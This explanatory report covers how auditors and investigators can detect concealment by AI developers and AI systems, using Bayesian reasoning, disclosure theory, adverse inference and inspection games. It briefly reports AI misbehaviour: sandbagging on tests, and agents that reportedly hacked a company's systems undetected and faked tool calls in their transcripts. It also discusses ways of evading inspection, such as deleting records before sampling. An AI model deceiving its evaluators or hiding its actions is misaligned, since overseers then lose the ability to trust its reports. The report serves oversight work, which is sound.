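# Detecting concealment by AI developers and AI systems that control the evidence

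## What it means to control the evidence

Auditors, weapons inspectors and journalists have long tried to find out whether someone is hiding something. Artificial intelligence complicates this work because the company that develops an AI model usually holds most of the evidence about it and decides how much of that evidence outsiders see. In this report, the investigated party is the developer or AI system that may be hiding something. The investigator is anyone outside it who tries to find out, such as an auditor, regulator, journalist or researcher.

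Suppose a developer announces that its new model passed every safety test, and the reader has only the developer's report. Even if every sentence in the report is true, the reader cannot tell how many tests the developer ran, whether it repeated the ones the model failed, or whether customers will use the same version of the model. Gaps of this kind are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research which found that evaluation reports omit details, making them hard to interpret. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that for outsiders to test a developer's reasoning properly, the developer must tell them which version of the model is under review, what evidence it relies on, what decision rests on the claim, and why test results should hold in real use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI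 Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld its negative findings.

### Four forms of control

The easiest way to control evidence is to select which true facts to show. For example, a developer might run ten tests and publish only the three that went well. The result is filtered evidence, which is true evidence that someone selected because of what it suggests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to do this in model cards, the fact sheets they publish with their models. The paper also discusses a subtler version, "safetywashing", in which a company discloses a lot, or scores well on formal metrics, without making anything much safer.

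Fabrication means writing a false record or altering a true one, for example by reporting a score that no test produced or deleting a line from a log. It is riskier for the culprit than selection because a false record can contradict another record, while selection leaves no false statement to catch.

The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US public companies, and its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who use a company's own information to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. Testing accuracy can expose fabrication but not selective reporting. To test completeness, the auditor has to know the full set the company chose from, and an outsider looking at AI tests seldom does. The standard also forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items onto the whole population, even if the auditors picked the items themselves, and this rule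 applies with more force when the party under suspicion picked them.

A developer can also limit which dates an inquiry covers, which questions the investigator may ask, and which systems and people the investigator may reach. It may then hand over everything within those limits. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model that nobody showed them. The auditors' finding is correct, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a judgment of the whole company.

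Lastly, someone can control the evidence by editing or analysing what the investigator has found. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers know they should discount the findings, but not by how much.

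Analysing a record can matter as much as editing it, though it looks more innocent. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) point out in *Transect* that the record of a long test of AI agents can run to hundreds of pages. Their own example generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Few people will read that much, so evaluators use language models to classify and summarise it. This gives the evaluators a great deal of choice in what they look for and how they label it. Whoever runs the summariser has much of an editor's power unless others can check the interpretation against the original record, which Pilditch and Voudouris built their software to allow.

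### How control changes the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should move a reader. In its odds form, for a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*, it reads:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When the ratio is 1, the observation is equally probable either way, so the reader learns nothing about the hypothesis from it.

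This example returns to the developer's report, using invented numbers. A reader thinks there is a one in five chance that the model has a serious flaw, or odds of 1 to 4. A sound model passes every test, while a flawed model has a 50% chance of passing any given test, independently of the others. The report lists three tests, and the model passed all three.

If the developer ran only those three, a flawed model would have produced this report with probability 1/8, and a sound model would have produced it for certain. The likelihood ratio for a flaw is therefore 1/8, which lowers the odds of a flaw from 1 to 4 to 1 to 32, and the reader's estimate from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

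Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and would print any three that the model passed. A flawed model passes at least three out of ten with probability 968/1024, so the ratio is about 0.95 and the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 19. The printed report is identical in both cases because the developer left out how many tests it ran. A reader who gives each practice an even chance, whether or not the model is flawed, ends up with an estimate of about 12 per cent.

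The other forms of control affect the same ratio. If a developer would write "passed" whatever happened, the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is also 1 for anything outside the limits of an inquiry. For example, if nobody examined a particular week, the inquiry's findings would be the same whether or not something happened in it.

A weakness of the rule is that the ratio depends on a guess about how the developer behaves. Two readers who trust the company to different degrees can draw different conclusions from the same report without either making an arithmetic error. A separate theory addresses how a developer's silence should change that guess.

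### Two possible concealers

So far the suspect has been the company. An AI system can hide things too, and it may hide them from the company.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with software tools. Most of what anyone knows about an agent's conduct comes from its transcript, the record of its messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results during a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but an investigator who has only that message cannot tell whether the reservation exists in the database.

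Transcripts often include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This text can be very revealing, but the model wrote it, and the developer decides whether outsiders see it raw, in summary or not at all. A model can also mislead without writing anything false, by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The developer then accurately reports a low score for some dangerous skill and wrongly concludes, in good faith, that the model lacks it.

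A company can therefore honestly pass on a false picture or dishonestly withhold truthful transcripts, and an investigation may face both problems at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, is the clearest case. OpenAI set the dates in scope, assembled the transcripts and could redact non-public details. Some of the agents had faked tool calls in those transcripts, and METR could not rule out that the model that did most of the reading had also misled METR.

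Investigators need different tools depending on whether the developer or the AI system is concealing evidence. Interviews, subpoenas and fines work on people. Studying a model's internals may expose concealment by that model, but it won't reveal anything about a second model that the company never mentioned.

### Concealment, ignorance, secrecy and delay

To conceal a fact, a party has to know it and withhold it because of what others would conclude. A fact can be missing from the record for at least three other reasons, so an investigator who notices that it is missing has not yet found concealment.

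A company may be unable to report what its AI systems have done because it hasn't noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents hacked through multiple systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

A developer may also have a good reason to withhold information. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny of AI developers, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons, because publishing them could help people who want to build such weapons.

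A company that has published nothing after ten days could be stalling, or it could still be investigating. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

These explanations look alike from outside because in each case the investigator observes nothing. That result is about equally probable under each explanation, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is near 1. Even a positive clue can be ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues write that if a company cannot account for all the computing power it has used, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be trying to mislead its auditors.

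The categories also overlap in practice. A single redacted line can hide both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. A developer that suspects a test would produce a bad result can choose not to run it, and can then truthfully say it doesn't know the result.

To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs observations that they predict differently. A dated internal message showing that managers knew about a failure rules out ignorance. A company with a genuine need for secrecy should withhold flattering details as well as damaging ones, and should be able to show the material to someone bound by confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted report for the public and a full one for the board, the executives and in some cases the regulator. If a company refuses even that, its claim to need secrecy is less credible. A company that is honestly delaying disclosure should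 give a date and eventually disclose.

Detecting concealment takes access and effort, which is why financial auditors distinguish error from fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect lighter AI audits to catch some mistakes but to be much less likely to catch intentional deception.

### Levels of access to a model

How much an investigator can learn about a model depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, using terms borrowed from software testing.

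With black-box access, the investigator can only send inputs to the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or the activity of some of its artificial neurons. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

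None of these levels covers the developer's source code, training data, documentation or findings from internal tests. Casper and colleagues call access to these materials outside-the-box access. It matters here because an investigator could have all of a model's weights and still not know that the developer's staff had found a problem.

Opinions differ on how much black-box access, the lowest level, is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and its results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. The second claim seems too strong when a developer or system may be concealing something. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The PCAOB similarly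 warns auditors that human staff may perform differently because they are being observed. Test results match practice only if the investigator is querying the version that customers use, and if that version responds to tests as it does to any other request.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. METR had rather more access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

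### Who wrote it, and who selected it

The PCAOB's general advice on reliability is to prefer evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company, evidence that the auditor obtained directly, and originals over copies. It adds that answers from company staff are never enough by themselves to show that a control works. Most of this advice can be reduced to two questions that apply to every kind of evidence about AI developers and their systems.

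| Kind of evidence | Who wrote it? | Who selected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with planted secrets | The model, about a secret that researchers gave it | The researchers, who know the right answer |
| Tests from outside | The investigator writes the questions and the model the answers | The investigator, within the access that the developer grants |
| Audits inside the company | Mostly company staff | The company and the auditor, on terms they negotiate |
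| Investigation of an incident on company premises | The AI agents involved, and the staff who explain their records | The company first, then the investigator from what it supplies |
| Logs | Machines, automatically | Whoever decides what the machines record and how long to keep it |
| Insiders' testimony | The insider | The insider, from what the job allowed them to see |
| Past cases of hidden facts that came out | Victims, journalists, insiders, sometimes the company | Partly luck: the secrets that held are missing |

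## What silence and selected facts allow one to infer

When the party under investigation selects the evidence, an investigator can draw inferences from both what it discloses and what it leaves out. How much the investigator can infer from either depends on how the party decides what to disclose.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines a "clever arguer" selling a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer is not allowed to lie, but he can withhold facts. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty ones do. Both statements are true. Yet a buyer who treats every such fact as if he had found it by chance will end up believing whatever the arguer wants, as long as the box has enough features to choose from.

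Yudkowsky's solution is to update on a fuller observation, which includes how the buyer learned that the box has a blue stamp. Someone who wanted to sell the box, and could pick among many facts, told him about it.

He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The report is weaker evidence that the coin favours heads if the speaker went looking for heads, as with three test passes picked from ten. If the speaker listed every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance that the coin favours heads falls from 50 to 6 per cent.

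Filtered evidence still has some value, and Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Someone who has followed a dispute for years already knows the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to imagine that an opponent's one-sided case conceals more of them. Someone who first hears about the dispute from only one side does have reason to suspect that good points for the other side were left out. Most readers of a developer's safety report are in this position, because they have seen no other results for the model.

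### A pass picked from several runs

Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test 20 per cent of the time and a safe model passes it 90 per cent of the time. A developer promises to run the test once and publish the result either way, and its model passes. A pass is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A reader who began with even odds should now be 82 per cent confident that the model is safe.

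Now suppose the developer runs the test five times, with independent results, and publishes one pass. An unsafe model fails all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so it has a pass to show in the other 67 per cent of cases. A safe model almost always has one. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{1-0.1^5}{1-0.8^5} = \frac{0.99999}{0.67232} \approx 1.5$$

and the same reader should be only 60 per cent confident. The more runs the developer can choose from, the less a published pass is worth.

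| Runs to choose from | Chance that an unsafe model has a pass to show | Chance that a safe model has one | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 2.75 |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1.01 |

If the developer repeats the test until the model passes, a reported pass is equally probable for a safe model and an unsafe one (a ratio of exactly 1), because any model that sometimes passes will eventually pass. Only the number of attempts then helps distinguish the two. A first pass on the fourth attempt is about 114 times more probable for an unsafe model than for a safe one, but a report that mentioned only the pass would look like good news.

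The table assumes independent runs. If a model gives the same answers every time, five runs give the same result as one, and the developer gains nothing by picking among them. Selection helps a developer most when the runs differ, for example when the developer enters several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest score.

These sums are easy because the reader knows which rule the developer followed, which is usually not the case. Abram Demski argued in a 2020 essay listed under GreaterWrong's *Filtered evidence* that modelling the filter can be computationally very hard. For example, twenty pass-or-fail tests can come out in about a million ways, and for each one the reader has to ask whether the developer would have published this particular selection. The reader also has to consider many possible publishing rules, and a developer that knows how its readers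 reason can change its rule in response.

A reader can calculate the ratio under both the most trusting and the most suspicious rules that fit the known facts. In the example above, that gives 4.5 and something close to 1. If both ratios lead to the same decision, the rule doesn't matter. If they don't, the most useful thing to ask the developer is how many times it ran the test.

Knowing the number of runs also makes the absence of a pass informative. If a reader knows that the developer ran the test five times and would publish any pass, but none appears, the reader can conclude that the model failed every time. Five failures are about 33,000 times more likely for an unsafe model than for a safe one.

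### Unraveling

In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, others can infer from a person's silence everything that person is withholding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the box blank or label it "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty.

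Suppose AI models have five safety levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally common. Each developer knows its model's level and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. It wants the public's estimate of that level to be as high as possible. If every developer stays silent at first, the public will assign each model the average level, 3.

| Qualities still silent | Public's estimate of a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
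|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Each time the best developers leave the silent group, the public's estimate of those who remain falls, and someone else finds it worthwhile to disclose. In the end, only developers of quality 1 have no reason to speak, and the public correctly infers that a silent developer has the lowest quality. This process is called unraveling. The rounds are steps in an argument and need not happen in sequence, because a developer that can think ahead will disclose immediately.

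Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. In his proof, the salesman can always show everything, so he never has to accept an estimate below the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high either. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

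Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows his best results, so the buyer should assume that every result left out is no better than the worst one shown. If a developer shows ten results from forty comparable tests, readers can likewise assume that the other thirty are no better than the worst of the ten, but only if they know that there were forty tests.

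Some qualities of a product, such as how well a car is built, are too expensive to prove. Grossman argues that the seller can still guarantee the buyer against an event both can observe, such as a breakdown, and that buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for a defined kind of accident, since an accident is easier to observe than a model's safety.

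Unraveling needs all of the following assumptions:

- The developer has the evidence, and outsiders know that it does.
- Outsiders can check whatever the developer discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a named test is more like the weight, and "our safest model yet" is more like the boast.
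- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better, and outsiders have no other information about the developer's quality.
- Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and the developer expects them to.

Real markets fall well short of full disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) note in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Much packaged food carried no nutritional information before labelling became compulsory.

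When the assumptions fail, even a party with good news may prefer to keep quiet for reasons beyond protecting trade secrets or security. Jin and her co-authors cite a 2011 paper by Michael Grubb on firms that withhold favourable information because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later. An AI developer that publishes a test result for one model might well worry about what people will think if it publishes nothing for the next.

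A good reputation can also explain silence. Harbaugh and To (2005) found that when the audience has some information of its own about the sender, the weakest of the senders with good news have the most reason to announce it, so an announcement can make the sender look bad. A developer that everyone already considers careful may therefore not mention that it passed an easy test, and readers shouldn't treat its silence as a bad sign.

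### When there may be nothing to disclose

The assumption that matters most for AI developers is that outsiders know the evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledged that this was a strong assumption, since it means his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the amount of data uncertain but left that case for others. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, took up the problem in 1985 with a model in which a company's managers may or may not have received any information, and investors can't tell which.

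In a simple version, let *g* be the probability that a developer's model is good and *q* the probability that the developer has conclusive evidence about it, which is the same whether the model is good or bad. A developer with evidence that its model is good publishes it. A developer with evidence that its model is bad, or with no evidence, stays silent. No developer with evidence would gain by switching, because people trust a model proven good more than one whose developer is silent, and trust a model proven bad less.

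Bad models therefore always come with silence. Good ones do so only when there is no evidence, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{1-g}{(1-g)+g(1-q)} = \frac{1-g}{1-qg}$$

If 80 of 100 developers have good models (*g* = 0.8) and half of the developers have evidence, 40 publish good news and 60 stay silent. Of the silent developers, 20 have bad models, or 33 per cent. If 95 per cent have evidence instead, 76 publish and 24 stay silent, and the same 20 developers with bad models make up 83 per cent of the silent group.

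However, a silent developer with a bad model is not necessarily concealing it. When half of the developers have evidence, only 10 of the 20 with bad models know about the problem. The other 10 have no evidence to withhold. The last column below gives the probability that a silent developer is withholding a bad result.

| Probability that evidence exists (*q*) | Chance that a silent developer's model is bad | Chance that it is hiding a bad result |
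|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The likelihood ratio of silence is 1/(1 − *q*), whatever the value of *g*. It is 2 when *q* is 0.5 and 20 when *q* is 0.95. The ratio rises most steeply as *q* approaches 1, so an outsider can learn little from silence unless the evidence almost certainly exists.

Investigators who can't obtain a test result may still be able to establish that the test took place, perhaps from the developer's published promise to run it before every release, an outside tester's invoice or an employee's remark. That alone can make an otherwise uninformative silence damning. A developer that announces an outside assessment and then quietly drops out has supplied part of this evidence itself.

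A developer can protect itself by not collecting evidence. Jin and her co-authors cite 1985 work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showing that a seller may choose not to collect data on a product's quality so that nobody can later demand the results. A developer keeps *q* low in the formula by declining to run a test it could easily run, which leaves its silence ambiguous.

What outsiders can infer from a developer's decision not to test a model depends on what the developer suspected at the time. If the developer had no idea how the test would turn out, skipping it reveals nothing about the model, though it may reveal something about how much the developer cares. If early trials went badly, skipping the full test is a milder form of hiding the result. A law that requires developers to publish their test results but doesn't require them to test still allows this, and may give them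 more reason to do it.

### Whether people draw the inference

Unraveling also depends on people being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game that closely matches the theory. The 2018 revision of their working paper contains the detailed figures.

The main experiment had 324 participants, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. They played 45 rounds in pairs that changed at random. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or skip the report, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Everyone knew these rules, and every sender had a number to report, so *q* was 1.

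In theory, senders should report every number except possibly 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender reports nothing. Senders reported more than 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 44 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s.

Senders were right to withhold 2s, because receivers guessed too high when a number was hidden. In the sessions where players never learned how a round had turned out, the average hidden number was between 1.7 and 1.8, while the average guess was between 2.2 and 2.3. A receiver who ignored silence would have guessed 3, so receivers treated silence as bad news but underestimated how bad it was.

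When the researchers asked players afterwards what they had expected of each other, senders had a good idea of how receivers would guess, but receivers were less accurate about senders. Players without feedback thought that senders reported about 27 per cent of the 2s, when senders actually reported about 42 per cent. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender held a 2 and underestimated the chance that the sender held a 1. Experience as a sender didn't correct this error. In one group without feedback, players switched between the two roles at random, and as receivers they still guessed about half a point too high.

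Feedback reduced the error in another group, where players learned the secret number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff after every round. Over the whole game, their guesses were about 0.2 too high on average, compared with 0.5 in the groups without feedback. The error almost disappeared in the last 15 rounds, when the average guess was 1.50 and the average secret number was 1.46. Senders in this group also moved towards reporting every number except 1. Players who kept the same role throughout and received no feedback were still guessing about 0.6 too high at the end.

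Other remedies did little. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number exactly. Those players' guesses didn't improve significantly in five further rounds. Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't significantly help receivers either. In a version with ten possible secret numbers instead of five, receivers again guessed too high.

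The players were students who earned about $27 on average, and a professional auditor might do better. But the game was also unusually easy, because the receivers knew that the sender had a number, knew the full range of possibilities and could trust every report. Readers of an AI developer's publications have none of these advantages. They also seldom get the kind of feedback that helped the receivers, since a person who wrongly gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may not find out for years, if ever. Jin and her co-authors expect voluntary disclosure to work for qualities that customers notice at once, such as whether cereal is crunchy, and to work less well for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. It seems likely to work less well for hidden flaws in an AI model too, since customers may not notice those at once either.

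Jin and her co-authors describe a field study with a similar result, in which Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) examined film studios that don't let critics see a film before its release. Studios tend to do this with their weaker films, and the data suggest that audiences don't fully infer that a film withheld from critics is likely to be weak. Doubt about whether the studio has a film to show can't explain this mistake, because the film is about to be released. Unlike the students, these audiences were spending their own money on a familiar kind of product, but they learned whether a film was any good only after buying a ticket.

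### Adverse inference in the courts

As Yudkowsky describes it, courts ordinarily rely on two opposed sides, each with a motive to present what the other would leave out. This method fails when only one side holds the evidence. A judge or jury may then assume that evidence a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party's case, which is called an adverse inference.

A famous early example is the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the shop refused to give them back. Because the goldsmith did not produce the jewel, the judge told the jury to value it as if it had held the finest stones that would fit the setting. The judge made the assumption that was worst for the goldsmith and still consistent with the known facts, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer does when a salesman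 leaves something out.

Modern courts are more cautious than earlier ones about inferring that missing evidence was unfavourable. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic records. Before a court may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, it must find that the party that lost them should have kept them because of actual or expected litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of the information. Even serious carelessness isn't enough. The court must also find that nothing can restore or replace the records. When a party still has the evidence but doesn't produce it, judges generally ask whether the party controlled it and would naturally have produced it if it had been favourable.

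These conditions serve much the same purpose as the assumptions behind unraveling. Proof that the records existed raises *q* to 1, and proof of intent rules out an innocent loss. A journalist or researcher investigating an AI developer can rarely establish either as firmly as a court can, so they should rarely treat silence as harshly as a court would after making those findings.

The main objection to adverse inference is that it punishes parties with a legitimate reason for secrecy. The silence formula can show how serious this is. Suppose that a developer with good evidence keeps it confidential with probability *s*, for reasons unrelated to the result. The formula becomes

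$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{1-g}{1-qg(1-s)}$$

With *g* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.95, the chance that a silent developer's model is bad was 83 per cent when no developer had reasons to keep good results confidential. If half of the good results stay confidential, the chance drops to 32 per cent. Of the 100 developers, 62 would then be silent, and a judge who assumed that all of their models were bad would be wrong about 42.

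US courts generally don't let a jury draw a negative inference from a party's decision to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, because the privilege would offer little protection if using it counted as an admission. For trade secrets, courts usually limit who sees the material instead. A judge can examine it in private, or order the party to show it only to people bound to keep it secret. The party then doesn't have to choose between giving up its secret and looking guilty.

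## How an inspector should choose what to examine

An investigator who can examine records directly has less need to interpret silence. But a large AI developer holds far more test results, messages and transcripts than anyone can read, so the investigator can only read a sample. The choice of who selects that sample affects what it can reveal.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a developer's records are incriminating and that anyone who reads one will recognise the problem. A record drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − *f*. If the investigator draws *n* records from a large pool, the chance that at least one is incriminating is

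$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 per cent of the records are incriminating, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. The total number of records hardly affects these chances, so a sample of 300 works about as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand, as long as 1 per cent are incriminating in both.

| Share of records that are incriminating | Chance of finding one in 100 | Chance of finding one in 300 | Records needed for a 95% chance |
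|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Random sampling exposes frequent behavior well but is poor at catching single events, because people can examine only a limited number of records closely. METR traced 100 messages in the Hugging Face case, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly miss something that happened once in a million records.

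Finding a single event takes a near-complete search even when the pool is small. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 sealed casks, where a thief needs to break only one seal. An inspector has to check 84 seals to have a five in six chance of finding the broken one, which takes seven hours at five minutes per seal.

The formula also assumes that the investigator recognises an incriminating record when reading it. If the investigator misses half of such records, the chance of success with 300 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69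 per cent chance if the fault persists and the auditor chooses the 8 controls afresh each year.

These figures don't apply when the developer picks the records. A developer that knows which records are incriminating will hand over 300 others, so the chance of finding anything is zero whatever the value of *f*. A reader can then learn nothing from the clean result, as with a test repeated until the model passes.

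Letting the investigator draw the sample isn't enough if the developer can first remove records from the pool. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are incriminating and the developer deletes 90 of them. A random sample of 300 then has only about a 26 per cent chance of including any of the remaining ten. If the developer deletes all 100, the pool shrinks by just 1 per cent, but no sample can include an incriminating record. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a party might tamper with the pool to make detection less likely. In an accounting example from the PCAOB, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't discover debts that the company left out, even by checking every entry.

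An inspector therefore needs independent evidence of what the pool should contain, such as invoices for computing power or an unbroken run of serial numbers. The developer should commit to a complete list of records before the inspector picks from it, and should then have little time to alter the ones picked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies this approach to the chips that train AI models. Inspectors would specify a random sample by the chips' unique identifiers, and the data centre would give them access to those chips.

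Sometimes a record selected from the list is missing. The PCAOB has told auditors to consider whether counting such items as misstated would change their conclusion. An investigator who suspects concealment can apply a harsher rule and count every missing record as incriminating, so that the developer gains nothing by losing a record after it is selected.

A developer might also try to hide a forbidden training run by using fewer chips for longer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers inspectors who sample chips at intervals and look for saved copies of a model's weights from such a run. The tactic improves the developer's chance of escape by less than 5 per cent, because the inspectors sample each chip more often during the longer run. The paper estimates that an organisation about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites,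 could monitor training runs of 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. Smaller runs would require many more samples.

### How often to inspect

Inspectors must also decide when to look, and a party with something to hide will plan around that decision. Game theorists have studied the problem since the early 1960s, first for arms control. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, Dresher's 1962 model was probably the first inspection game published in the open literature. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

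In a simple version, a developer gains *G* from a violation and pays a penalty *F* if an inspection finds it. An inspection takes place with probability *p* and finds an existing violation with probability *d*. On average the developer makes *G* − *pdF* by violating and nothing extra by complying, so inspections deter it when

$$p \ge \frac{G}{dF}$$

If the gain from a violation is *G* = 10, the penalty is *F* = 50 and an inspection detects a violation with probability *d* = 0.4, the expected penalty from an inspection is 20, and inspections deter if they take place at least half the time. Doubling *d* to 0.8 halves the required probability of inspection to 0.25. If the gain were above 20 and *d* still 0.4, even certain inspection wouldn't deter, and the inspector would need a better method of detection or a larger penalty.

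This version assumes that the violator keeps the gain after detection. Avenhaus and Krieger also analyse games in which detection removes the gain, and *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) analyses this case for AI systems that submit misleading reports to an auditor. The threshold then falls to *G*/(*d*(*F* + *G*)), or about 0.42 in the example. Which version fits an AI developer depends on when the concealment is detected. The developer may lose the whole gain if an inspector exposes a hidden test result before the model's release, but a year after release it will already have earned the revenue.

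The penalty, *F*, is often the weakest part of the calculation. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a country unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains, and he examined how world opinion and the injured country would respond. If nobody acts on an inspector's findings, *F* is zero and no number of inspections will deter violations.

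Deterring violations also takes much less inspection than reliably detecting them. In the worked example, a developer that violates anyway has only a 20 per cent chance of being caught (0.5 × 0.4). *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of two countries that agree to restrain their AI development. A country that secretly pushes ahead has 12 months before its rival can catch up. Inspections that produce a finding every 31 months on average are just enough to deter it, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, cutting that to 5 per cent would take almost eight times as many findings per month. However, the two countries won't join an agreement that costs them more to verify than they gain from it.

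A clean inspection can therefore be weak evidence of compliance even when the inspection regime is an adequate deterrent. If *d* = 0.4, an inspection misses an existing violation 60 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.6. A reader who put the chance of a violation at 20 per cent should lower it only to 13 per cent.

### Why inspections must be unpredictable

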